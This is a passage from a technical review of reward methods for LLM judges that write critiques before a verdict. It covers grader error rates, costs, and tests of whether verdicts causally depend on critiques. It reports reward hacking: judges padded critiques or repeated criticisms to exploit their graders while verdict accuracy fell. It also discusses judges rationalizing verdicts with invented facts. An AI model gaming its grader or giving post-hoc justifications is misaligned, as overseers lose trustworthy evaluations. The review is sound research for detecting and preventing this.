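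This is a good reason to reward the verdict as well, but not to withhold the critique's reward when the verdict is wrong, because the two could be rewarded separately. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested separate rewards with their seven-billion-parameter judge. A right verdict still earned 1, but a critique that matched the human one earned its bonus even when the verdict was wrong. The table gives the judge's average accuracy in per cent.

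| When the critique earns a bonus | Published average | Average of all seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Only with a right verdict | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| With any verdict | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Never | 61.6 | 61.6 |

Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the gate adds only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. The judge trained without it keeps about two-thirds of the gain over verdict-only training. The published averages differ by 2 points, but one of them covers only six benchmarks. The gate helped most on RewardBench 2, by 2.3 points, while the judge without it did better on WPB, a test of writing preferences, and on SCAN-HPD, which covers subjects from role-play to mathematics.

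The quality of the critiques during training is better evidence for the gate. At first, both judges' critiques resembled the human ones about equally. The judge without the gate was rewarded for its critiques in more cases, but they later stopped improving or became less like the human ones.

Critique quality may be rewarded only when the verdict is right because the critique grader makes errors. Suppose that 70% of critiques with right verdicts are sound, compared with 5% of those with wrong verdicts, and that the grader misjudges one critique in ten. Then about 95% of the critiques it accepts are sound when the verdict is right, but only 32% when the verdict is wrong. If critiques with wrong verdicts could also earn the bonus, most of their bonuses would go to bad critiques.

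Li and colleagues withhold their bonus from wrong verdicts for another reason. They argue that rewarding the critiques behind wrong verdicts could separate the critique from the verdict and invite reward hacking. They cite earlier work on multi-turn reinforcement learning, but in none of their ablations do they give the bonus regardless of the verdict.

### Wrong and disputed labels

The gate depends on the label being right. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, or if the two responses are about equally good, a judge may write an excellent critique, choose the response it supports, and receive no reward.

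GRPO also makes such a critique less likely in future. Suppose the label in the group of six was mistaken, and the two judgements marked wrong had picked the better response. The one whose critique scored 0.7 gets −0.80 under the bonus rule, even for the passages that describe real faults. With a correct label and the same critique score, it would have got +0.95. The lucky guess for the worse response gets +0.20 under the mistaken label.

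A verdict-only reward also penalizes the judge for disagreeing with a wrong label, but adding a critique score can make this worse. If the score is based on a reference that supports the label, as in R-Align, the labeling error affects both $o$ and $q$.

Disputed labels may be common in matters of taste. For their creative-writing test, Binghai Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to label each of 350 comparisons and removed the 41% on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Such filtering is harder for large training sets. RM-NLHF's training data includes 12,000 comparisons from LitBench, which bases its labels on the number of upvotes each piece of writing received.

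Zongqi Wang and colleagues reply that the gate discards little of value, because wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. But they count a critique as flawed when it has low similarity to the critiques of the annotators who chose the label. Annotators who prefer B mainly explain what is wrong with A, while a judge that prefers A mainly explains what is wrong with B. Their critiques would probably have little in common even if both were entirely true.

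The measure leaves little room for honest disagreement about which fault matters more. A judge of the Tips advertisements could accurately report both A's missing product name and B's missing idea of playing in advance, but treat B's fault as more serious and choose A. RM-NLHF compares only the judge's core arguments with the annotators'. Because the annotators chose B, their core arguments are unlikely to include B's missing idea, so the judge's main reason would go unmatched.

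Some evidence suggests that the measure reflects more than agreement with the label. The researchers checked 49 critiques by hand for whether each one correctly identified problems in the responses, and the measure usually agreed with them. But 49 critiques are too few to say much about those with wrong verdicts. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, critiques with wrong verdicts still covered more than half as much of the human reasoning as critiques with right ones. That suggests that many of them contain something worth keeping, even if few would pass a strict test.

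A more independent test would use DeCert's soundness score, which depends on neither the label nor the annotators' reasons, to compare critiques that reach the right verdict with those that reach the wrong one.

Rewarding critique quality only when the verdict is right is easier to justify when the label rests on a checkable answer. If only one response solves an equation correctly, a judge that prefers the other has usually missed an error or invented one, and its critique deserves little credit. In creative writing, a wrong verdict may mean only that the judge's taste differs from the annotators'. The rule is therefore more likely to leave a good critique unrewarded in subjects that need a judge than in those where a program could often check the answer.

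Sun and colleagues' ranking reduces this problem slightly. From the group of six, it would pair the right verdict whose critique scored 0.8 with the wrong verdict whose critique scored 0.1. DPO would not use the critique that scored 0.7, so a mistaken label would not count against it. But if that critique had been the only one with a wrong verdict, the method would have used it as the example to avoid.

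## How often critique graders err, how judges exploit them, and what they cost

Withholding the critique reward when the verdict is wrong limits the damage a bad critique grader can do, but it doesn't improve the grader. In most methods so far, the grader is a language model. Its random mistakes weaken the training signal, and its consistent mistakes teach the judge to write whatever the grader overrates.

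### Asking directly or comparing with a human critique

Zongqi Wang and colleagues used their 49 hand-labelled critiques to test how well three models could tell correct critiques from flawed ones. Each model first judged directly whether a critique was correct, then compared it with the annotators' own, counting either every point or only the core arguments. The table shows how often each approach was right, using F1 for the comparisons.

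| Grader | Asked directly | Compared on all points | Compared on core arguments | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% | $15.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% | $2.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% | $0.60 |

RM-NLHF uses GPT-5 mini to compare core arguments, a method that gave the right answer for 42 of the 49 critiques (86%). With so small a sample, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Gemini got 45 right, too small a lead to establish that it is better at this task. The evidence that comparing works better than asking directly is much stronger, because GPT-5 mini got 24 right when asked directly and 42 when comparing, and the ranges for those two results don't overlap. The 86% may be slightly too high, because the team chose this method after trying seven ways of scoring on the same 49 critiques.

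GPT-4o mini's score of 27% is far worse than chance, which suggests a consistent bias. It may have approved nearly everything. If it approved all 49 critiques, then only 13 were correct, and rejecting every critique would have scored 73%, the same as Gemini when asked directly. The paper doesn't report how many critiques were correct or how many of each grader's errors were false approvals, so it's unclear whether 86% is a large or modest improvement on rejecting everything.

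A short calculation shows what such error rates do to training. Suppose a matching critique earns a bonus of $\lambda$, and the grader is wrong with probability $e$ whether the critique is sound or flawed. A sound critique then earns $\lambda(1-e)$ on average and a flawed one earns $\lambda e$, so the difference between them is

$$\lambda(1-2e)$$

At 86% accuracy, the judge keeps 71% of the signal a perfect grader would give. Given the uncertainty in the test, that share could be anywhere from under 50% to about 86%. At 49% accuracy, the bonus is just noise.

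Comparing a critique with a human one is easier than grading it directly because the human critique already lists the faults. Without it, the grader has to find the faults itself, which is nearly the judge's whole job.

### Agreement between graders

Several papers check a grader against another model rather than people. Binghai Wang and colleagues scored the rationale consistency of a range of judges twice, once with a large Qwen3 model and once with DeepSeek-R1. The scores were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006. They conclude that the choice of grader hardly matters because matching two lists of reasons is fairly easy.

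That conclusion holds for ranking judges, but it rests on scores averaged over a large test set, which hides disagreement about single critiques. Suppose two graders' scores for the same critique typically differ by 0.2, with neither grader consistently higher. Over 1,000 comparisons, their averages would differ by only about $0.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.006. Training uses each critique's score separately, so this noise stays in the rewards. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The grader used in training was a third model, a smaller Qwen3 chosen for speed.

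Lai and colleagues checked their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, against human annotators. The annotators read 53 critiques in which Qwen3-14B had reached the right verdict and judged whether each was consistent with the reference critique. Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 of 0.904, which probably means five or six disagreements. With so few critiques, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from the high seventies to the mid-nineties in percentage terms. The annotators checked only for consistency with the references, so this test doesn't show whether the references were right.

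Lai and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b to grade critiques during training because it agreed with Gemini more than three Qwen3 models did, with an F1 of 90.7% on RewardBench 2, 83.5% on HelpSteer3 and 84.3% on PPE-Preference. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed with Gemini less than the 14-billion-parameter one on all three benchmarks, so size alone did not predict agreement.

The 90.7% is the least informative of these figures, because a grader that accepted every critique would score almost as high. On RewardBench 2, Gemini accepted about 80% of the critiques behind Qwen3-14B's right verdicts, so accepting everything would give an F1 of 89%. On HelpSteer3, Gemini accepted 60%, so accepting everything would give only 75%, and the 83.5% reflects some real ability to tell good critiques from bad. If we treat the F1 figures as simple rates of agreement and assume that the two models' errors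 are unrelated, gpt-oss-120b would agree with people about HelpSteer3 critiques roughly 77% of the time. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because the human check covered only Gemini.

EnGRICH has a similar gap. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to assess both the lists of key points and the checker's labels. By that measure, the lists became more accurate as the number of human critiques rose from none to 12,000, while the checker was already accurate and improved only slightly. The researchers suggest the untrained base model might work as the checker. This fits the 49-critique test, where even a weak model could compare a critique with a good list.

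### Finding errors and omissions without a reference

A grader with no reference has to detect when a claim doesn't follow or an important step is missing. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, measured both abilities in three models from 2025. They used solutions to mathematics problems instead of critiques, because people had already checked every step. They took 450 solutions with no step marked wrong or unhelpful and had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps.

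In one test, the graders saw the solution up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Both tests also included the unaltered versions, to count false alarms. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | One step: error caught | One step: false alarm | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: false alarm |
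|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The high detection rates for whole solutions are misleading. Even o4-mini, the best of the three, reported an error in 40% of the solutions in which human checkers found none. If half of all solutions were faulty, 30% of its reports would be false alarms. Some of these may be real errors that the checkers missed, but missed errors are unlikely to explain so many reports.

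Grading a critique claim by claim can still produce many false alarms, despite the lower rates for single steps, because each claim checked adds another chance of error. If o4-mini separately checked 13 steps, the median number in these solutions, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 76% of sound solutions. With six claims, the figure would be 48%. DeCert is exposed to this problem because its soundness score for each criterion depends on the weakest claim.

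The graders were worse at detecting omissions. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the graders to score completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores on the same scale, with access to the full solution and the deleted steps.

| Steps deleted from the middle | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
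| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

When 70% of the middle of a solution was missing, or around 40% of the whole solution, more than half of each model's scores were still 3 or 4. The scores also ranked the solutions poorly. Their correlation with the reference ranking was at most 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was almost zero when few steps were missing.

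The reference scores came from a model, so they may be wrong in absolute terms. But the two GPT-4.1 columns show that the same model gave the most heavily cut solutions 2.95 when it saw only what remained and 2.17 when it could see what was missing. A grader that reads only a critique is likely to mistake fluency for completeness in the same way, which is a good reason to list the important issues first, as EnGRICH and DeCert do.

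Mathematics may also be easier to grade than critiques, which are nearly all prose. The steps whose errors o4-mini caught contained far more mathematical symbols than those it missed, and the errors that all three models missed were mostly in prose. Current graders may do considerably better, though, because Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task and all three models have since been replaced.

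The three models often missed different errors. All three caught the altered step in 79.8% of cases, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining them could raise detection above 98%. But if a single objection were enough to reject a step, the false alarms would also add up.

### How judges exploited their graders

A test on a fixed set of critiques can't show how well a grader will work once a judge is training against it. In the test on 49 critiques, the most accurate method was having Gemini 2.5 Pro measure recall over all the human points, which was right 46 times. RM-NLHF doesn't use this method. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried recall as a reward early on, the judge learned to fill its critiques with points, and its accuracy on benchmarks fell as its reward rose.

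Recall worked on the fixed set of critiques because nobody had trained the judge that wrote them to maximize recall. The team switched to F1, which penalizes unmatched claims. Average precision is partly open to the same exploit, because unmatched claims after the last match don't lower the score.

F1 worked for longer, but when training continued for many more steps, the judge began repeating the same criticism. Its critiques became extremely long and the reward for them rose implausibly, while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

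The paper doesn't explain how the repetition earned more, but the F1 formula suggests that repetition helps only if the grader miscounts matches. Suppose a critique makes one argument, which matches one of four human arguments. Its F1 is 2/5, or 0.4, too low for the bonus. If the judge writes the argument three times and the grader counts three matches, F1 rises to 6/7, or 0.86. A careful grader would count one match among three arguments, and F1 would fall to 2/7, or 0.29.

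The size of the bonus explains how the judge could earn more reward while its verdicts got worse. With a bonus of 0.5, a judge that is right 75% of the time and earns the bonus on 30% of its right verdicts averages a reward of 0.86. If its accuracy drops to 70% but it earns the bonus on 90% of its right verdicts, its average reward rises to about 1.02. A rising critique reward combined with falling accuracy is therefore a useful warning sign in such training.

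Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried to stop the repetition by telling the grader to check first whether the critique repeats itself. They don't report a separate test of this fix, and it relies on the grader following the instruction. Binghai Wang and colleagues' one-to-one matching is a more reliable safeguard because a program can ensure that a repeated reason counts only once.

A grader can also become less accurate as the judge's writing changes. This happened to the fixed version of MetaRM, RM-NLHF's score predictor. Updating MetaRM during training kept it accurate, as measured by agreement with scores Gemini had calculated from the human critiques. The updates were based on GPT-5 mini's scores, so if a judge finds a way to fool GPT-5 mini, the updates will train MetaRM to reward the same thing on the 78% of the data that has no human critiques.

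EnGRICH's checker stays fixed throughout training, so in principle it could go out of date too. But it compares a critique with a written list, which is a narrower task than predicting a score, as MetaRM does. MetaRM is probably more likely to rely on stylistic features that change as the judge trains.

### Time, outside models and human work

Checking a verdict takes almost no time, but grading a critique can take longer than writing it. Zongqi Wang and colleagues report how many seconds each training step took.

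| Training | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only reward | 156 | 655 |
| RM-NLHF, grading after all critiques are written | 289 | 874 |
| RM-NLHF, grading while the judge is still writing | 196 | 766 |

For the smaller judge, writing the critiques took 95 seconds and grading them with GPT-5 mini took 113 seconds. Doing one after the other nearly doubled the length of a training step. When the two ran in parallel, grading finished 20 seconds after writing, and training took 26% longer than with verdicts only.

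For the larger judge, the increase was 17%. GPT-5 mini, the outside grader, added only five seconds, because its grading time barely depends on the judge's size and it ran in parallel with the 376 seconds the larger judge took to write its critiques. Nearly all the rest came from MetaRM, which is a copy of the judge and so takes longer to update and run when the judge is larger. It took 197 seconds per step with the larger judge and 41 with the smaller one.

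At these speeds, parallel grading lengthens the full 1,200-step training run from 52 to 65 hours for the smaller judge and from 218 to 255 hours for the larger one, on 32 Nvidia A100 processors. Li and colleagues report that EnGRICH's extra training time is comparable to RM-NLHF's. EnGRICH's list-writer and checker are small sets of weights added to the judge's own base model, so it makes no outside calls once the judge's training begins. It discards both after training, and the finished judge is about as fast as one trained only on verdicts.

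Zongqi Wang and colleagues list the fees for outside models as a limitation but don't say what they paid. With 256 comparisons per step, eight critiques of each and human references for 22% of the data, a full run would produce about 540,000 critiques for GPT-5 mini to grade. If each took 1,000 tokens at the listed price, grading would cost around $1,100, compared with $8,100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues expect that larger judges could eventually grade themselves and avoid the fees, although a judge that grades itself is likely to overlook its own errors.

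Model-written references cost less than continual grading because each comparison needs only one reference. Lai and colleagues could therefore use Gemini 3 Pro to write the references, though not to grade during training.

Few prices for human critiques have been published, but the work involved can be estimated. HelpSteer3 has at least three written explanations per comparison, so the 36,255 comparisons in RM-NLHF's training data required more than 108,000 explanations. At five minutes each, that would be about 9,000 hours. Filtering adds to the work. Binghai Wang and colleagues needed about five annotations for every creative-writing comparison they kept, because they dropped those on which their annotators disagreed.

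They argue that the extra work is still small. Annotators already have to read both responses to choose one, and asking for reasons makes them choose more carefully. They think new datasets should include reasons from the start, and that the main expense is adding reasons to the many existing datasets that have only labels. Li and colleagues found that even 3,000 human critiques among 60,000 comparisons helped somewhat, and 12,000 helped more.

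### The methods compared

The papers measure cost in different ways, so this table ranks costs only roughly. The reliability figures aren't directly comparable either, because some come from people and others from models.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Measured reliability | Error it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (CriticGPT) | Contractors to insert bugs and rank critiques | Very high | Good agreement on inserted bugs, poor on ordinary code | An invented bug that convinces the rater |
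| Matching human points, Binghai Wang and colleagues | Human reasons for every comparison, and a grader | High | $R^2$ of 0.983 between two graders' average scores | False details in a matching reason, and false claims after the last match |
| Matching core arguments, Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Human critiques, and an outside grader | High | 42 of 49 correct | False details in a matching argument |
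| MetaRM, Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Human critiques for part of the data, and a second model as large as the judge | Medium | Accurate only with constant updates, as measured against Gemini | Errors that its training scores also miss |
| EnGRICH, Li and colleagues | Human critiques for a fifth of the data | Medium | Checker consistently accurate, according to GPT-5.5 | Fabrications about anything outside the list |
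| R-Align, Lai and colleagues | A strong model to write references, and an open model to grade | Medium | F1 of 0.90 between Gemini and people, and 0.84 between the training grader and Gemini | A reference that rationalizes a wrong label |
| Quotation matching | Quotations marked with their source, and a short program | Very low | Exact, for whether the words occur | A genuine quotation that doesn't support the claim |
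| Meta-verifier (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Experts' ratings of earlier analyses | High at first, then medium | Analyses improved from 0.85 to 0.96, by its own ratings | Real faults that the analysis leaves out |
| Claim counting (MetaCritique) | A strong model, a reference answer and a reference critique | High for each critique | 88–89% agreement with people on single claims | True claims that don't justify the verdict |
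| DeCert | Labels, and models to list issues and check claims before training | Medium | Noticed 89.5% of invented evidence, with false alarms on 16.5–20.5% of harmless additions | Issues missing from its list |
| Separate judgements of each criterion (STEP-GRM) | A small second model, and criteria written by a larger one | Low to medium | Judge right on 66% of matched criteria, against 56% without the second model | A verdict that contradicts the criteria |

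## Whether the verdict comes to depend on the critique

These methods all grade the text of a critique, but none tests whether a different critique would have led the judge to a different verdict. A critique can be true, match human reasons and support the verdict without having influenced it.

| Property | Question | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The critique is true | Do the responses have the faults and merits it describes? | The responses |
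| It matches human reasons | Did people give the same reasons? | A human critique |
| It supports the verdict | Are its true claims enough to justify the choice? | The critique, the verdict and a rule for weighing the claims |
| It causes the verdict | Would the judge have chosen differently after a different critique? | The judge itself, run again with another critique |

### Measuring causal dependence

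To measure causal dependence, a researcher gives the judge the same two responses twice, once followed by a critique favouring A and once by a critique favouring B. Causal dependence is the resulting change in the probability that the judge chooses A:

$$D = P(A \mid x, c_A) - P(A \mid x, c_B)$$

Here $x$ is the request with its two responses, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two critiques.

Suppose a judge chooses A with probability 0.95 after the critique favouring A and 0.90 after the critique favouring B. Then $D$ is 0.05, and the critique hardly affects the verdict because the judge has settled on A from the responses. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.15, $D$ is 0.75, and the verdict depends largely on the critique.

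In ordinary use, these two judges could look much the same. If both wrote only critiques favouring A, the judge with a $D$ of 0.05 would choose A 95% of the time and the judge with a $D$ of 0.75 would choose it 90% of the time, so the judge that largely ignores its critiques would contradict them less often.

A fair test has to remove any statement of the winner from the critiques. Otherwise a judge could get a high $D$ by copying the conclusion from the last line without weighing the reasons.

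### What a content reward leaves open

A judge writes its verdict after reading the responses and its own critique, so either could determine the choice. The reward depends only on the finished critique and verdict. Suppose a judge chooses response A from the responses alone, then writes an accurate critique that covers every important issue and is enough to justify A. It earns the same full reward as a judge that reached its verdict by writing the same critique.

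More training of the same kind may not separate these two judges. $D$ depends partly on what a judge does after a critique favouring B, but a judge that strongly prefers A on this pair rarely writes one. If all eight of its critiques favour A, the rewards provide no information about what it would do after a critique favouring B.

When a judge writes a critique favouring the wrong response, the usual rewards give it no reason to follow that critique. Suppose the label is A, and the judge has written a false critique favouring B that earns a critique score of 0. The table shows what each verdict would earn, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for the ranking.

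| Rule | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 0 |
| Bonus | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking | 0.67 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

When a judge's critique is false, the first three rules give it a higher reward for ignoring the critique in its verdict. Under multiplication and all-or-nothing, it gets no reward either way. Ignoring a false critique is sensible, but the judge must then base its verdict on something else.

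When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the critique, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its critiques. Under verdict-only training, critiques got worse while verdicts earned almost the same reward, which suggests that many verdicts did not depend on a good critique.

### How the reward can still constrain verdicts

A content reward may still affect verdicts. A judge biased towards longer answers will sometimes choose the worse response. To earn a good critique score, it must then find true reasons that are sufficient to justify that choice, and often there are none. This fits the finding by Zongqi Wang and colleagues that wrong verdicts rarely come with sound critiques, though their measure allows little disagreement with the annotators.

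The constraint is looser when both responses have real faults. A judge biased towards Response A in the Tips example could truthfully write that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. A grader that checked only for false statements would accept this critique. In the earlier illustration of DeCert's coverage score, that issue had a weight of 2 out of 9, so a critique that mentioned nothing else would score at most 0.22. Having to cover the other issues makes the biased verdict hard to defend.

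Most methods already give no reward to verdicts that disagree with the label, so requiring the critique to justify the verdict adds most when the label itself is mistaken. Suppose careless annotators preferred a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one. If only the verdict were scored, a judge biased towards length would earn full reward for agreeing with them, but it would struggle to write an honest critique that justified the choice. A developer could also apply this requirement after training, by discarding verdicts whose critiques fail a check. That would help even if the critiques hadn't caused the verdicts.

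Training might also make the verdict causally dependent on the critique without requiring it to be, because writing the critique may be the easiest way to reach the right verdict. A judge comparing two long programs may not be able to tell at first reading which one crashes, but may find out by tracing each program in writing. Its verdict would then depend on what it wrote. On easy comparisons, the judge has less need to write anything, so its verdict may depend less on the critique.

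In RM-NLHF, however, the judge reasons at length before it writes its critique, and the critique reward does not score this reasoning. The verdict could therefore depend on the reasoning, while the critique only reports it.

### RM-NLHF's causal account

In an appendix, Zongqi Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding critiques moves reward modelling from statistical correlation to "causal alignment". They suppose that each comparison involves qualities $z_1, \dots, z_K$, such as factual accuracy and politeness, each with a weight $w_k$ for how much it matters in that comparison. For a factual question, accuracy should far outweigh politeness. They call the qualities and weights together the causality of the reward.

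A scalar reward model must compress all this into one number, ideally close to $\sum_k w_k z_k$. Its training labels do not identify the qualities behind each preference, so it relies on patterns across the dataset. If the preferred responses are often detailed, the model may reward detail even where it is irrelevant. Specifying the qualities in advance helps with tasks that have clear rules, but developers can rarely list the right ones for open-ended conversation. A judge can instead name the relevant qualities for each comparison.

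The appendix then splits the probability of a judgement into two parts:

$$P(c, v \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(v \mid c, x)$$

where $c$ is the critique and $v$ the verdict. According to the appendix, a verdict-only reward supervises only $P(v \mid c, x)$, while RM-NLHF supervises $P(c \mid x)$ as well and so aligns the judge directly with the causes of the preference.

This is a reasonable account of why a judge learns more from written reasons than from labels. But it is about what causes people's preferences, and a judge could describe those causes perfectly without using them to reach its verdict.

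The formula does not show that the critique causes the verdict either. It holds for any two random variables, whichever comes first. The same joint probability equals $P(v \mid x)\,P(c \mid v, x)$, which describes a judge that chooses a winner and then explains why. $P(v \mid c, x)$ is also conditioned on the responses, so the verdict could depend on them alone.

The contrast between the two kinds of training is also overstated, because under GRPO a verdict-only reward changes the critiques too, even though it doesn't score their content.

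The researchers cite a shift in their judges' vocabulary, from general praise to words like "unusable", as important evidence for their account. But a judge that chose its verdict first and then explained it better would show the same shift. Showing that the critique affects the verdict requires an experiment that changes the critique and measures the effect on the verdict.

### Changing the labels on a summary

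Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges respond to information that should not matter. Five open models with seven to nine billion parameters each made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should clearly win. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

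The researchers then left the summaries unchanged and added labels. One label attributed the first summary to a language model, and the other attributed the second to an older system that extracts sentences from the document. They tried three sets of instructions:

- **Direct:** give a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Criteria:** evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decide.
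- **Locked evidence:** write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then score the summaries using only those notes, without changing them.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the first summary, without and with the labels.

| Judge | Direct | Criteria | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
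| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

With the direct and criteria instructions, the labels changed hundreds of verdicts even though the summaries stayed the same. Differences in accuracy or fluency therefore cannot explain those changes, whatever the judges wrote in their explanations. The published instructions for both formats also put the verdict before the explanation, and because these models write from left to right, the explanation could not affect the verdict.

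It is less clear what about the labels attracted the judges. If it was the words "language model", swapping the labels should have pulled verdicts towards the second summary. But the appendix reports that the direct judges still chose the first summary between 750 and 1,000 times after the swap, and its interpretation of this result conflicts with the main paper's. Some judges may have favoured the first summary whenever labels were present. In another test, the researchers showed judges swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time with the direct instructions and 5–22% of the time with locked evidence.

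Asking judges to consider criteria did little to protect their verdicts from the effect of padding. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary, the share of verdicts favoring it rose by 4–11 percentage points with the direct instructions, 9–14 points with the criteria, and at most 2 points with locked evidence.

The judges with locked evidence declared a tie in 82–94% of comparisons, with or without labels. A tie was usually the right answer for near-identical summaries, but a judge that always declared a tie would look just as robust as these did. The paper reports no margins of error.

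The researchers also report that explanations changed greatly under the labels even when verdicts did not, with an average distance of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to believe. By the paper's formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, but two explanations about the same pair of summaries would normally have a positive similarity.

The experiment shows that something other than the summaries can determine a verdict. It never changes a critique, so it does not measure $D$.

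### Replacing the justification

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) replaced the justifications of LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with every position in its output blank and can fill them in any order, so a researcher can supply the justification and leave only the verdict blank. LLaDA had to decide whether the evidence it was given supported or refuted each of 500 real-world claims, and it was normally right 86.2% of the time.

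Devasier first forced LLaDA to give the wrong verdict and let it write a justification around it. Another model sorted the results:

| Justification for a forced wrong verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer | 44% |
| Defended the verdict with a logical error | 37% |
| Defended it with an invented fact | 13% |
| Other failures | 6% |

Critiques that defended a wrong verdict therefore nearly always contained a mistake that a careful grader could have caught. This supports the idea that checking critiques constrains verdicts, at least where the evidence settles the answer. When a judge is choosing which of two advertisements is better, it can more easily defend either choice honestly.

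Devasier then removed words that gave away the verdict, such as "true" and "unsupported", and had LLaDA fill in a new verdict after each of these justifications. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it was given justifications that people had written for the dataset.

Since 44% of the corrupted justifications supported the right answer, a model that followed every one of them would have scored about 44%, and a model that ignored them would have scored about 86%. LLaDA scored 57.3%, roughly two-thirds of the way from ignoring them to following them all. Its accuracy fell to 17.2% on claims the evidence supported, but only to 73.4% on claims the evidence refuted.

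LLaDA's verdict clearly depended on the justification when a researcher supplied one. But when LLaDA wrote its own, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before the justification was complete, even if its instructions put the justification first. A high $D$ therefore shows that a judge would respond to a different critique, but does not prove that the judge's own critiques produce its verdicts.

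*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) similarly separates three claims about a judge's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it works): that they contain information about the right verdict, that changing them changes the verdict, and that the judge actually used the information. The paper's evidence covers only the first two.

On a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time on average. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations and human labels reached 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from learning that shorter answers usually won, but the classifier still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. A judge's activations can therefore contain information that points to the better response even when the judge chooses the other one.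 Similarly, a judge may give good reasons in an accurate critique without basing its verdict on them.

Devasier's experiment is limited evidence about judges. It involved one model, a single run and justifications of about 48 tokens, and the model checked facts instead of comparing responses. A judge that writes from left to right may behave differently.

A limited search found no experiment that swapped, edited or deleted the critiques of a judge trained on critique content. In the closest experiment, Sun and colleagues edited the responses instead, and their judges' critiques usually changed to match. DeCert also made verdicts less sensitive to the order of the responses, but that does not necessarily mean the verdicts depend more on the critique.

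The missing test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give the same responses, with the same critiques, to two judges built on the same model, one trained with a critique reward and the other with a verdict-only reward. Comparing their values of $D$ would show whether the critique reward made a difference. Sun and colleagues have released their code and models, so outsiders could run the test on DeCert's judges.

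### Judging faithfulness by reading

Researchers often call a model's reasoning faithful without altering it to see whether the answer changes. In CRAFT, for instance, Liu and colleagues have a model check that the plan, citations, reasoning and answer are consistent. A model that picked its answer first could pass this check by making the rest match.

Scores based on reading a model's text also depend on the reader. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which twelve open models had switched to a wrong answer after seeing a hint that favoured it. The experiment had already shown that the hints affected the answers, so Young only had to judge whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged this, and used three methods to do so.

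| Method | All hints | Hints that invited agreement with someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 38 fixed patterns of words | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| The same search, then a vote by three models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The methods disagreed most on hints such as a professor's suggested answer. In 883 of these cases, the search and vote together counted the reasoning as faithful while Claude did not. The reverse happened only twice. For another type of hint, the same two methods differed by 2.9 points overall.

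Young attributes the disagreement mainly to different standards. The word search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. A model can mention a professor's suggestion, claim to have reached the same answer independently, and pass only the word search.

Even the ranking of models depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the search and vote but seventh by Claude's decisions, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Similarly, a claim that some kind of training makes critiques more faithful could hold under one method but not another.

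Measuring $D$ avoids this problem because nobody has to infer causes from the text. It still involves choices, such as which critiques to substitute and how to remove their conclusions, so a study should report results for several sets of critiques.

### Making the verdict depend on the critique

A developer could also design the system so that the verdict has to depend on the critique. The simplest way is to have one model read the responses and write a critique, then have a second model choose a winner from the critique alone. The responses can then affect the verdict only through the critique, so a grader who reads the critique sees everything the second model used.

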